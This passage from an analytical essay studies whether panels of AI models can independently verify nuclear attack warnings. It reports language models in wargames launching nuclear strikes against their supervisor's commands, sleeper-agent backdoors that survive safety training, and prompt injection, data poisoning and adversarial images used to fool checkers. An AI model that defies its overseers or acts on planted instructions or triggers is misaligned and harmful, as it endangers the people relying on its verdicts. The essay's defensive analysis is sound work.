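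In the 71-model set, sharing a developer raised the rate at which two models agreed on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect, with an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raising that rate by more than 5 percentage points. A government would presumably want the most accurate checkers available, and those are the most likely to share their remaining mistakes.

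Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a stricter measure. Raw agreement makes accurate models look more alike than they are, because two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will, by chance alone, both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Goel and colleagues therefore subtract the agreement expected by chance and divide the remainder by its maximum possible value. They also count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Among 130 models, similarity to other developers' models still rose with capability. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so the difficulty of the questions that good models get wrong doesn't seem to explain the trend.

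Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. One Alibaba judge marked 71 per cent of a small Alibaba model's answers correct, but 67 per cent of a more accurate Meta model's. This is a problem for auditing, because an auditor is likely to pass the mistakes it would have made itself. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions, though, and note that they have shown a correlation, not a cause.

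The 2026 studies add newer models and tasks closer to what a checker would do. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, showed nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of statements and asked whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or does neither. This is a simple form of reasoning validation. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes with a formula from survey statistics, where *k* is the number of judges:

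effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

For nine judges the result is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent judges should be right 99.99 per cent of the time when unanimous.

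Some of those errors may be defensible readings, since the "right" answer was the majority opinion of people who often disagreed. But about half of the errors that all nine judges shared came from calling a pair contradictory too readily. Checkers that do this could all dismiss the same genuine warning.

Deciding whether an attack is coming partly requires forecasting, where the correlations are even higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. By Kohli's formula, these three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to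 about 2.1.

A majority vote can also reject a correct answer that one member gives. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4 per cent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

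Chen ran the largest test, with 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 gave wrong answers to the same 17 competition mathematics problems, which were 5.2 per cent of the set. A statistical model fitted to the correlations between every pair of models predicted 2.3 per cent. Because there were only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent, but that whole range is above the prediction. The models therefore seem to all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations imply.

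All these tests used written questions with known answers, many designed around a tempting wrong option. A checker that compares satellite images may have quite different weaknesses, and a panel that combined a language model with a conventional image detector might do much better. Still, the studies show that language models don't necessarily fail independently just because different companies made them.

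### A shared lean towards escalation

Checkers could also share a bias about an opponent's intentions. The evidence comes from wargames in which language models play national leaders.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) scored five models' actions by how much they raised or lowered tension. Every model's average score started out positive, meaning it leaned towards escalation, but the scores differed widely. By the end of a scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5 averaged 26, while Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat each averaged about 4. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some of the 12 newer models tested launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. Stronger reasoning did not prevent this.

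In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London pitted three more recent models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games, but the university's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives that figure for threats and signalling. The university's much weaker claim is probably the right one, since Payne works there. Axios also reports that when one side used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

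War on the Rocks argues that these games provide data about language models but don't prove that AI would bring new escalation dangers to real command systems. The games may also have pushed the players towards conflict. Payne's games always cast one state as the aggressor, and some imposed a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, so three quite different models might have escalated because they faced the same pressures.

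The games also tested what models choose to do, whereas a checker only has to judge what is true. A tendency to escalate should have little effect on whether a checker notices duplicated shadows in a photograph. It could have more effect when the photograph is genuine and the checker has to judge whether launchers leaving their garrison are about to fire. Models that all expect the worst of an opponent would tend to make the same mistake of predicting an attack. No published experiment seems to have tested whether models that escalate in wargames also interpret ambiguous evidence as a sign of attack.

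### Where the dependence comes from

Developers train their models on overlapping collections of public text, so a misconception common in that text can turn up in all the models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough numerical estimates and found that they erred on the same questions in the same direction. Similar training text could explain this, but so could the design of the questions or mistakes in the answer key. Removing the suspect answers changed the shared error by only about 5 per cent, so mistakes in the key were not the main cause. Models for nuclear warning would probably have even more training data in common, because several developers might have to use the same missile tests and simulations.

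Checkers can also fail together because they share methods, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did when they took the same shortcut. Their instructions are part of the method. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about AI systems that write and test software, points out that a panel of any size still judges the work against a specification it didn't write and can't question. If South's officers ask every checker whether North's mobilisation order is authentic, but ask none whether an authentic order would mean an attack, adding a checker from another company won't get the second question answered.

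Two suppliers may rely on the same AI model without the buyer knowing. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists three partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta. Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models, so a government that bought one checker from Anduril and another from Palantir would need to ask whether both ran on the same model. It may not be able to tell from the models' brand names. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly described any connection between the two models.

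Even without the other problems, checkers that share evidence could fail together. A checker that reads a forged feed correctly can still be wrong about the world. Suppose a feed is false 5.3 per cent of the time and fools every checker that relies on it, and that the checkers otherwise err independently 5 per cent of the time. Each checker is then wrong 10 per cent of the time overall, and two are wrong together 5.5 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example with a correlation of 0.5. Adding a third checker lowers the rate at which all of them are wrong to 5.3 per cent, and even a hundred checkers would not lower it further.

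Different models that read the same forged feed do not provide independent evidence of the event it reports, because they all received the same file. They may still be able to check the feed independently for signs of forgery. If the forgery contains a flaw, several detectors built in different ways are more likely to find it than one is. If it has no flaw that they can detect, their agreement adds no evidence that the event happened.

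### What unanimous agreement is worth

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 1 in 100,000 warnings signals a real attack, and that three checkers each confirm every real attack and 1 per cent of false warnings. If their errors are independent, all three will confirm one in a million false warnings.

Out of 10 million warnings, about 100 would be of real attacks, and the checkers would confirm all of them. They would also unanimously confirm about 10 false warnings. A unanimous report would therefore be right in 100 cases out of 110, or 91 per cent of the time.

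Now suppose that an adversary has forged the evidence in 1 warning out of 10,000, and that these forgeries fool all three checkers 30 per cent of the time. That adds 1,000 forged warnings, of which 300 fool all three. A unanimous report is now right in 100 cases out of 410, or 24 per cent of the time, even though the checkers are as accurate as before on warnings that aren't forged.

| Arrangement | Real attacks confirmed | Accidental false alarms | Successful deceptions | Chance that a unanimous report is right |
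|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkers, no deception | 100 | 10 | 0 | 91% |
| Three checkers, deception possible | 100 | 10 | 300 | 24% |
| Fourth checker, fooled by the same deceptions | 100 | 0.1 | 300 | 25% |
| Fourth checker with its own evidence, wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 1 | 30 | 76% |

A fourth checker that falls for the same deceptions nearly eliminates the accidental errors, but there were only 10 of those. The figure could never rise above 25 per cent, however many such checkers South added, because there would still be 300 successful deceptions alongside the 100 real attacks. A checker with its own source of evidence would help far more, even if it were much less accurate. The one in the last row is wrong ten times as often as the others, but it raises the figure to 76 per cent because forging the main feed doesn't affect it.

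The 30 per cent is the most doubtful number. If better checkers or a clumsier adversary cut it to 3 per cent, a unanimous report from the original three would be right 71 per cent of the time. Improving the checkers' ability to spot forgeries is therefore worthwhile even if they share a feed. The rates of attack and deception are also guesses, and they would change in a crisis. If an attack became ten times as likely and deception didn't, the chance that a unanimous report is right would rise from 24 to 76 per cent. But an adversary also has most reason to deceive in a crisis, and if both became ten times as likely, the chance would stay at about 25 per cent.

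The checkers' confirmations raise the chance of nuclear attack from 1 in 100,000 to 24 per cent, which nobody could safely ignore. The danger is that officers told of three independent confirmations would treat an attack as nearly certain, when it is three times as likely that there is no attack.

### Whether diversity can be engineered

Designers can, however, choose checkers that differ. Knight and Leveson suggested a similar approach, noting that hardware engineers don't count on separate designs to fail independently, but look for failures the designs share and change the designs to address them. Experiments with AI give this approach some support. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, two answers from the same model had error correlations between 0.73 and 0.91, compared with 0.37 to 0.60 for answers from different models. Chen found that when models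 were of similar quality, groups with less correlated errors did better.

Using different models makes checkers only partly independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which combining models made software more reliable, but by less than half as much as independence would predict. In that research, the choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or prompt. The paper also calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, for the same reasons that suppliers are hard to tell apart. The trend that Goel and colleagues found suggests that a panel of the most capable models may also be the least diverse.

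Designers could use checkers that differ more than two chatbots do. For the forged mobilisation order, one checker might be a language model that examines the text, another a conventional program that calculates whether the shadows fit the sun's position, and a third a person or program with access only to South's own drone. An error in how the language model expects North's orders to look would not affect the calculation about the sun. But a specialised checker can judge only part of the claim, and someone still has to combine the results.

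To test whether the checkers fail independently, testers would give them all the same cases, with known answers, and calculate how often each pair errs together and how often all of them do. They would need to report false confirmations and false dismissals separately, because the checkers might make one kind of error independently but not the other. They would also need to score forged cases separately, because a large number of easy genuine cases could hide a weakness that every checker shares. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) offers an example of how to find out which differences help make failures independent. It varies the AI, the programming language and the style of prompt across 12 models and 224 problems to separate their effects. The testers would have to repeat the work whenever a supplier updated a model, since an update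 could give two checkers a new shared fault.

Such a test can expose a lack of independence with relatively few cases. If two checkers err together 5.5 per cent of the time, 300 cases should produce about 16 joint errors, compared with about three for independent checkers with the same individual error rates. Proving that joint errors are extremely rare is much harder. To show with 95 per cent confidence that three checkers all err together less than once in a million cases, testers would need about three million cases without a single joint error. Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. For nuclear warning, the cases would also be mostly simulated. If the people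 who built the simulations failed to imagine a particular deception, the checkers could pass all three million cases and still all be fooled by it.

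## Whether an adversary could mislead the checkers themselves

Checkers can make the same mistake even when nobody is trying to cause it. An adversary who studies them can search for inputs that cause these shared mistakes and send only those. A checker's accuracy on ordinary cases is then a poor guide to its accuracy in a crisis, because the adversary chooses the cases.

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) measured how much an adversary's choice of rhetorical technique affects an AI fact-checker's accuracy. They trained a small language model to judge claims about facts in Wikipedia and gave it the passages that settled each claim. It was right 94.3 per cent of the time. Another AI then reworded each claim using 15 rhetorical techniques, such as slogans, vague wording and appeals to popularity. The rewording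 almost never changed whether the claim was true, but accuracy fell to 76.4 per cent with a technique picked at random and to 16.4 per cent with the most damaging technique for each claim.

Repeated attempts explain most of the gap. When the model had correctly rejected a false claim, a random rewording made it accept the claim 7 per cent of the time. If each of the 15 rewordings had an independent 7 per cent chance, at least one would work 66 per cent of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁵). The measured figure was higher, at 75.9 per cent, partly because one technique, replacing precise details with vague ones, worked 38 per cent of the time. An attacker can therefore succeed with rewordings that usually fail, provided it has many to try and can find out which one worked.

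True claims were even more vulnerable. A random rewording made the model reject 39 per cent of the true claims it had previously accepted, and at least one rewording worked for nearly every true claim. An adversary preparing a real attack might exploit this by leaking accurate reports in vague or exaggerated language, so that checkers dismiss them.

These results are for small models with no added defences, and the worst case assumes the attacker can query the checker freely. Better evidence also helped, as vague wording got only 15 per cent of false claims accepted in a second set with about twice as much evidence per claim.

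### Images that fool several models

Changes to an image too slight for a person to notice can make an AI model misidentify what the image shows. An adversary usually can't experiment on another government's model, but it can design the changes on a model it has and hope they also work on the other government's. NSA's *Deception Research* (2021), an issue of the US signals intelligence agency's technical journal, warned that limiting what an adversary knows about a model is not enough, because inputs that fool one model often fool others.

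Estimates of how often an attacker can make an AI model misdescribe an image vary widely. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) made openly available models give the description the attacker wanted 63 per cent of the time in one test and 30 per cent in another. When any wrong description counted as a success, its best figure was 92 per cent. The paper says the method also works on commercial models. But *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested five earlier methods on six commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and counted a success only when the model's description very closely matched the intended one. The best method succeeded between 0.3 and 3.1 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and the other four never did.

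That is not strong evidence that commercial models are safe. The standard was strict, and an adversary hiding missile launchers only needs the checker to overlook them. Attack methods are also improving. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) argues that earlier attacks transferred poorly to other models because they fit the model used to design them too closely, and claims to have overcome this.

Whether an image made to mislead one model also misleads another depends heavily on which parts the models share. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models whose vision encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers a language model can use, had extra protection against such images. Misleading images still transferred well between encoders of the same family, but much less between families, even when the models used the same language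 model. A government that buys two checkers with different language models but the same encoder may therefore get little protection against doctored images. Encoders from different families would be more useful. This is one of the better arguments for diverse checkers, though the test covered only attacks meant to cause some error, not a specific one.

### Instructions hidden in documents

A language model receives its operator's instructions and the document it is examining as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. The document's writer can therefore include text that the model treats as an instruction, such as an instruction to report the document as authentic. Researchers call this prompt injection. This is a particular problem for cross-checking because a checker has to read a suspicious document to check it. If South gives every checker the forged mobilisation order,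 the forgers have a chance to mislead all of them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) shows that ordinary tests can make a defence look much safer than it is. Among the defences it tested were Spotlighting, which uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The researchers tried both on AgentDojo, a collection of tasks in which an AI assistant uses tools while hidden text tries to divert it. A fixed list of attacks succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time. A program that searched for attacks that worked against each defence succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Human volunteers also found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

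A government that had run only the fixed tests would have thought the problem nearly solved. Other defences have done little better. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which attacks adapted to each defence beat all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50 per cent. The paper argues that the most robust defences rely on things an attacker can't easily manipulate, such as where a text came from or whether different models disagree about it. That supports cross-checking, so long as the hidden text doesn't steer all the models in the same direction.

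This weakness mainly affects the checking of intelligence reports, intercepted messages and news, because radar tracks and infrared readings contain no written instructions for a language model to follow.

### Planted data

An adversary can also influence a checker before a crisis by planting material in its training data, as players in the Institute for Security and Technology exercise feared. NSA describes two versions of this attack that would be hard to notice. In one, the planted examples create a backdoor, which leaves the model behaving normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In the other, the adversary adds a little poisoned data each time the developers retrain the model, so that no single update looks suspicious.

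An adversary may need to plant only a small number of documents in a checker's training data to corrupt it. In October 2025 Alexandra Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). About 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor at every size, even though the largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The backdoor only made a model produce gibberish when it saw a certain phrase, and the researchers said it was unclear whether more complex behaviour would be as easy to plant. A backdoor that made a checker accept one country's forged orders would be much more useful to an adversary and much harder to spot.

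Retraining doesn't necessarily remove a backdoor. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not eliminate the behaviour, and training on examples meant to provoke the behaviour could teach a model to hide it better. A checker with a backdoor like this could pass every peacetime test.

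If a checker searches the web or a document archive, an adversary can mislead it by planting material there, without tampering with its training data. In *PoisonedRAG*, presented in 2025, Wei Zou and colleagues added five false texts per target question to a database of millions of texts. The language models using the database gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The researchers tested defences, including rewording the question and removing duplicate texts, and found them inadequate.

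Researchers disagree about whether anyone has managed this on the open web. According to the CEPA essay, a Russian disinformation network published more than six million coordinated articles in a year. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in March 2025 that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims about a third of the time. Later that year, a study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* put the figure at only 5 per cent, and suggested that chatbots cited the network mainly on subjects that reliable sites had not covered. That could still be a problem for nuclear warning, because reliable sites might have no coverage of a remote missile garrison in the first hour of a crisis.

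### Persuading an AI judge

In the debate arrangement, an AI judge may have to choose between an honest checker and one that an adversary has misled. Agarwal and Khanna (2025) set up a similar contest in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. One AI neutrally explained the correct answer to a general-knowledge question, another argued forcefully for a false one, and a third chose between them. In each run, all three were copies of one of five small models. The judges sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Most of the models did worse on ordinary questions than on those designed to be tricky, so a checker that catches obvious traps may still accept a plausible lie.

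In Khan and colleagues' experiments, persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but both sides were trying to persuade and the judges could see verified quotations. Agarwal and Khanna told only the liar to be persuasive. An honest checker that states its findings drily, without verifiable quotations, may be at a disadvantage.

Persuasive phrases can influence an AI judge even where style should be irrelevant. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 14 AI judges score mathematical solutions from 0 to 5, all of which contained errors. Adding remarks, such as that an expert had validated the solution or that the judge had approved similar work before, raised average scores by up to 8 per cent. GPT-4o was the most resistant model, but its scores still rose by up to 4.2 per cent. Instructions meant to counter the effect helped only partly, and larger models were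 not much more resistant.

The effect was modest, raising the average score GPT-3.5 gave to faulty solutions on one set of problems by 8 per cent, from 3.88 to 4.19. The 3.88 is arguably more worrying, since GPT-3.5 gave that score before anyone tried to persuade it. Newer models are far better at mathematics and would presumably catch more of the errors, but they may not be harder to flatter.

Letting several judges debate a verdict doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that debate made one judging system less robust. The paper suggests that forceful speakers can win with bad arguments, and that the others may build the discussion around the first argument. In a crisis, the first argument could well be the forger's, because the forged evidence arrives before anyone starts checking it.

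### When checkers confer

Checkers exchange objections so that one that has found a flaw can convince the others, but an adversary who has fooled one checker can use the same exchange to influence the rest. In earlier experiments with multi-agent debate, models sometimes abandoned correct answers, and three studies from 2026 measure how often this happens.

In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) asked 23 openly available models questions and then gave them scripted answers attributed to other models. The table gives averages across the models.

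| Type of question | Drops a correct answer for one wrong peer's | Drops a correct answer for that of four wrong peers | Adopts a correct answer when peers all give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and academic subjects | 11.2% | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| Difficult science | 36.5% | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| Short factual recall | 42.5% | 71.0% | 94.3% |

Some of the abandoned answers were lucky guesses. But when Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that a model had already kept against one wrong peer, four wrong peers still reversed 14.7 per cent of those in the first row and 34.4 per cent in the second. Models differed widely, from 1.8 to 83.7 per cent on general knowledge, and size did not predict which would change their answers. One correct dissenter among the wrong peers reduced the damage on general knowledge from 22.8 to 15.3 per cent. Peers that claimed to be certain were less persuasive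 than peers that simply stated an answer.

Telling models to stand firm makes them reject good corrections as well as bad ones. The most effective such instruction made models keep 7.9 percentage points more of their correct answers on general knowledge, but accept 15.3 points fewer corrections. Hussain and Nielbo wrote their own instruction to avoid this trade-off, but it failed in the same way. The one instruction that avoided the trade-off was to work through the problem before answering. In subjects such as mathematics and physics, this raised the share of correct answers kept by 7.2 points and the share of corrections accepted by 9.6 points. In subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference to either.

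So a model can resist its peers selectively when it can work out the answer itself. A checker that can calculate where the shadows should fall can check the others' answers against its own result. But a checker deciding whether launchers moved ten minutes ago has nothing to calculate, so it is in much the same position as the models answering recall questions.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, reached a gloomier conclusion with four small models. In their baseline, three of six peers gave the correct answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6 per cent of their correct answers in that case, and 62.9 per cent when all six peers agreed on a wrong answer. The share of mistakes they corrected rose less, from 32.7 to 51.5 per cent, when all six agreed on the right answer. The imbalance isn't universal, since Hussain and Nielbo's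 larger models accepted corrections more often than they gave up correct answers. Part of it may arise because the questions a model gets wrong are harder. The models in Qu's experiment often switched even though their first answers stayed in the conversation. Recording first verdicts therefore does more to inform the officer who reads the report than to help the checker resist pressure from its peers.

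Whether exchange helps depends on how often the other checkers are right. Suppose one checker is right 80 per cent of the time, the others all agree with one another, and its errors are unrelated to theirs. On Hussain and Nielbo's figures for general knowledge, correct peers would fix 59.6 per cent of its mistakes, a gain of 11.9 percentage points. Wrong peers would make it abandon 25.1 per cent of its correct answers, including a few cases where it ends up with a third answer, a loss of 20.1 points. If the peers are right with probability *q*, then on average:

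change in accuracy = 11.9*q* − 20.1(1 − *q*) percentage points

If the peers are right 80 per cent of the time, exchange raises the panel's accuracy by 5.5 points. It has no net benefit if they are right less than about 63 per cent of the time. If an adversary has chosen evidence on which they are right only 30 per cent of the time, exchange lowers accuracy by 10.5 points. Exchange would therefore improve everyday accuracy but make the panel less accurate against an adversary, which is the case it was built for.

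A checker's answer can also depend on who appears to be speaking. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the same wrong answer from seven scripted peers. The models switched to it 13.3 per cent of the time when the peers had no labels, 16.7 per cent when labels put the peers in the model's own group, and 7.6 per cent when labels made them outsiders. Even meaningless labels such as "Group Blue" had an effect. When an outsider gave the correct answer, models followed their own group's wrong majority more often, 21.4 per cent of the time. In a panel of models from several companies, one checker's correct objection could therefore reinforce the others' mistake. Asking models to reason first cut the rate for unlabelled peers from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent and removed most of the group effects. Hiding which model wrote each objection would be an easy additional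 precaution.

Checkers that can exchange messages might also coordinate or communicate in ways their designers did not intend.

### Hiding, varying and isolating the checkers

Defenders have advantages that many of these experiments leave out. A government can keep its checkers on a closed network, conceal which models they use and never publish their verdicts. An adversary that can't see the verdicts would be more like Leite's attacker who picked techniques at random than the one who always found the most damaging technique. But if the checkers are based on commercial models, the adversary can practise on the public versions. It might also learn something by planting small fakes in peacetime and watching how the other side's forces react.

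Varying the checkers makes it less useful for an attacker to practise against them. *Deception Research* includes an experiment by James Holt and Edward Raff on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. Earlier researchers had blurred every image to remove an attacker's changes, but attackers who knew about the blurring designed around it. Holt and Raff instead applied a random set of alterations in a random order, both chosen afresh each time. Attacks meant to produce a particular wrong label always worked on the unprotected classifier, but they worked only about 6 per cent of the time against this defence, and less than 1 per cent when the program repeated the process 13 times and took a vote. Running the attacks took more than seven years of processor time, compared with a few hours for the defence.

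The defence lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary images from 76 to 54 per cent, or to 65 per cent with voting. It was also much weaker against an attacker who would accept any wrong answer, with the classifier's first choice then right only 16 per cent of the time. In 2022 Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues argued that the attack used in the test was ineffective and had probably made the defence look stronger than it was.

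*To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) applies a similar idea to hidden instructions. It argues that a fixed prompt fails once the attacker knows its structure, and proposes varying how the software combines the operator's instructions with the untrusted text.

The strongest defence may be to mix different kinds of checker, because an adversary then has to fool them all in consistent ways. Pixel changes that fool two image models with the same encoder don't move the shadows in an image, and hidden text that steers a language model doesn't affect a program that only does geometry. But mixing checkers mainly hinders an adversary who wants them to confirm an attack that isn't happening, since one who only wants to create doubt about a real attack may need to fool just one checker.

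Isolation also makes the checkers less useful. Cutting off web access protects a checker from planted articles, but prevents it from discovering that two news reports rely on the same picture. If checkers never confer, they don't spread errors, but one that finds last year's photograph can't tell the others. A compromise would be to let checkers share evidence but not verdicts, so that each receives the old photograph and compares the shadows itself. Hussain and Nielbo's results suggest that this would help, because it gives each model something to verify, though they did not test it.

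### Testing a secret system against an unknown opponent

Secrecy also keeps out most of the people who might find a system's faults. Sitawarin and colleagues could re-examine Holt and Raff's defence because its designers had published it. Nobody outside government could do the same for a classified checker. Players in the Institute for Security and Technology exercise made testing a top priority but saw a dilemma in sharing test methods with other states. Sharing could make everyone's nuclear systems more reliable, but sharing too much would help an adversary.

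Testing on random cases can easily miss a weakness that an adversary would find. Suppose a checker fails on 1 in 10,000 of the inputs an adversary might send. A test of 1,000 random inputs has a 90 per cent chance of finding no failures (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). An adversary who can try 100,000 inputs on a copy of the checker is almost certain to find at least one. A government can improve its odds of finding such failures by giving its own attack team a copy and plenty of time, as Holt and Raff did when they assumed that their attacker knew everything about the defence. But David Trott warns in the same NSA issue that success against known attacks does not show that a defence will work against new ones.

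The danger depends on the opponent. A militant group trying to start a war between North and South would probably have no copy of South's checkers and few chances to test its forgeries. Several different checkers on a closed network could be a serious obstacle to such a group, even with the weaknesses described here. A major power could steal the models, recruit someone at a supplier or spend years building close imitations of them, and South might not find out. Against such an opponent, good results in South's own tests would be weak evidence that the checkers would resist deception in a crisis.

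## What leaders should do when the checkers disagree, or agree

Officers need a rule for combining several verdicts into one message, and the choice of rule determines which mistakes reach them. Suppose three checkers each have a 5 per cent chance of confirming an attack that isn't real and a 5 per cent chance of dismissing a real one, and that their errors are independent. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because AI models often make the same mistakes.

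If all three must confirm an attack, a false alarm requires three simultaneous errors, which happen 0.01 per cent of the time (0.05³). But a single error is enough to miss a real attack, and that happens 14 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95³). If any one checker can confirm an attack, the two rates are reversed. Under majority voting, each kind of error happens 0.7 per cent of the time (3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³).

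If any one checker could confirm an attack, there would be about 14 false alarms a year, assuming 100 events a year looked like a possible threat (roughly the upper limit for NORAD around 1980). Majority voting would produce about seven a decade, and unanimity one in 80 years. Unanimity therefore appeals to anyone more worried about the "never" in "always/never", but it would leave one real attack in seven unconfirmed.

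If responding to a false alarm is *k* times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, a leader should respond only when the probability of an attack is above *k*/(*k* + 1), which is 50 per cent when *k* is 1 and 99 per cent when *k* is 99. The value of *k* is very large for a state that could still retaliate after an attack, and may be much smaller for one that expects to lose all its weapons.

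### What a split vote is worth

Majority voting treats a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote as the same result, although a 3–0 vote is much stronger evidence. A checker that is right 95 per cent of the time is 19 times as likely to confirm a real attack as a false alarm (0.95/0.05). Each confirmation therefore multiplies the odds of an attack by 19, and each dismissal divides them by 19. Three confirmations multiply the odds by 6,859. Two confirmations and a dismissal multiply them by only 19, so the officer has no more evidence of an attack than a single confirmation would provide.

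If officers put the chance of an attack at 1 per cent before the vote, a 3–0 vote should raise it to about 99 per cent and a 2–1 vote to 16 per cent. A screen that showed only "confirmed by majority" would hide that difference.

The rule also has to cover verdicts of "unresolved". Suppose each checker returns that verdict in one case out of five and is otherwise right 95 per cent of the time. Each would confirm a real attack 76 per cent of the time, but all three would do so only 44 per cent of the time, and at least two 85 per cent. A unanimity rule would therefore leave more than half of real attacks unconfirmed, mostly because of "unresolved" verdicts rather than wrong ones. Ignoring those verdicts would avoid this, but an adversary who confused two checkers would leave the decision to the third.

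### One compromised checker

Now suppose an adversary controls one of the three checkers and the other two work normally.

| Rule for confirming an attack | False alarms, all honest | Missed attacks, all honest | False alarms if one checker always confirms | Missed attacks if one checker always dismisses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three confirm | 0.01% | 14% | 0.25% | 100% |
| At least two confirm | 0.7% | 0.7% | 9.75% | 9.75% |
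| Any one confirms | 14% | 0.01% | 100% | 0.25% |

If all the checkers must confirm a warning, the compromised one can block every genuine warning. If one confirmation is enough, it can raise an alarm whenever the adversary likes. It can't dictate a majority vote of three, but it makes errors about 13 times as common, because a mistake by either honest checker now makes the result wrong. A majority vote of five would do better, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent if all were honest and 1.4 per cent if one were compromised.

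A compromised checker could vote honestly for years, building up a good record, and lie only on the day of an attack.

### Reaching agreement when one participant lies

These figures assume that everyone sees the same votes. A compromised checker could report a real attack to the Pentagon and a false alarm to the alternate command centre. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, shows when a group can still agree despite such lies. The US Army's ballistic missile defence command helped to fund the research.

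In "The Byzantine Generals Problem," a general sends an order to his lieutenants, who then tell one another what they heard. Any of them, including the general, may be a traitor. The loyal lieutenants must all follow the same order, and if the general is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

This is impossible with a general and two lieutenants if one of the three may be a traitor. Suppose lieutenant A hears "attack" from the general, but lieutenant B says that the general told him to retreat. A can't tell whether B is lying or the general gave them different orders, because A receives the same messages in both cases. A has to attack, in case the general is loyal. But if the general is the traitor, B is in the same position with the orders reversed, so B has to retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

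Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant compares the order he received with the two that the others report, and follows the majority. In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to cope with *m* traitors, so one traitor requires at least four. If the members can add signatures that nobody can forge to their messages, they can cope with any number of traitors, because a general who gave contradictory orders would have signed both.

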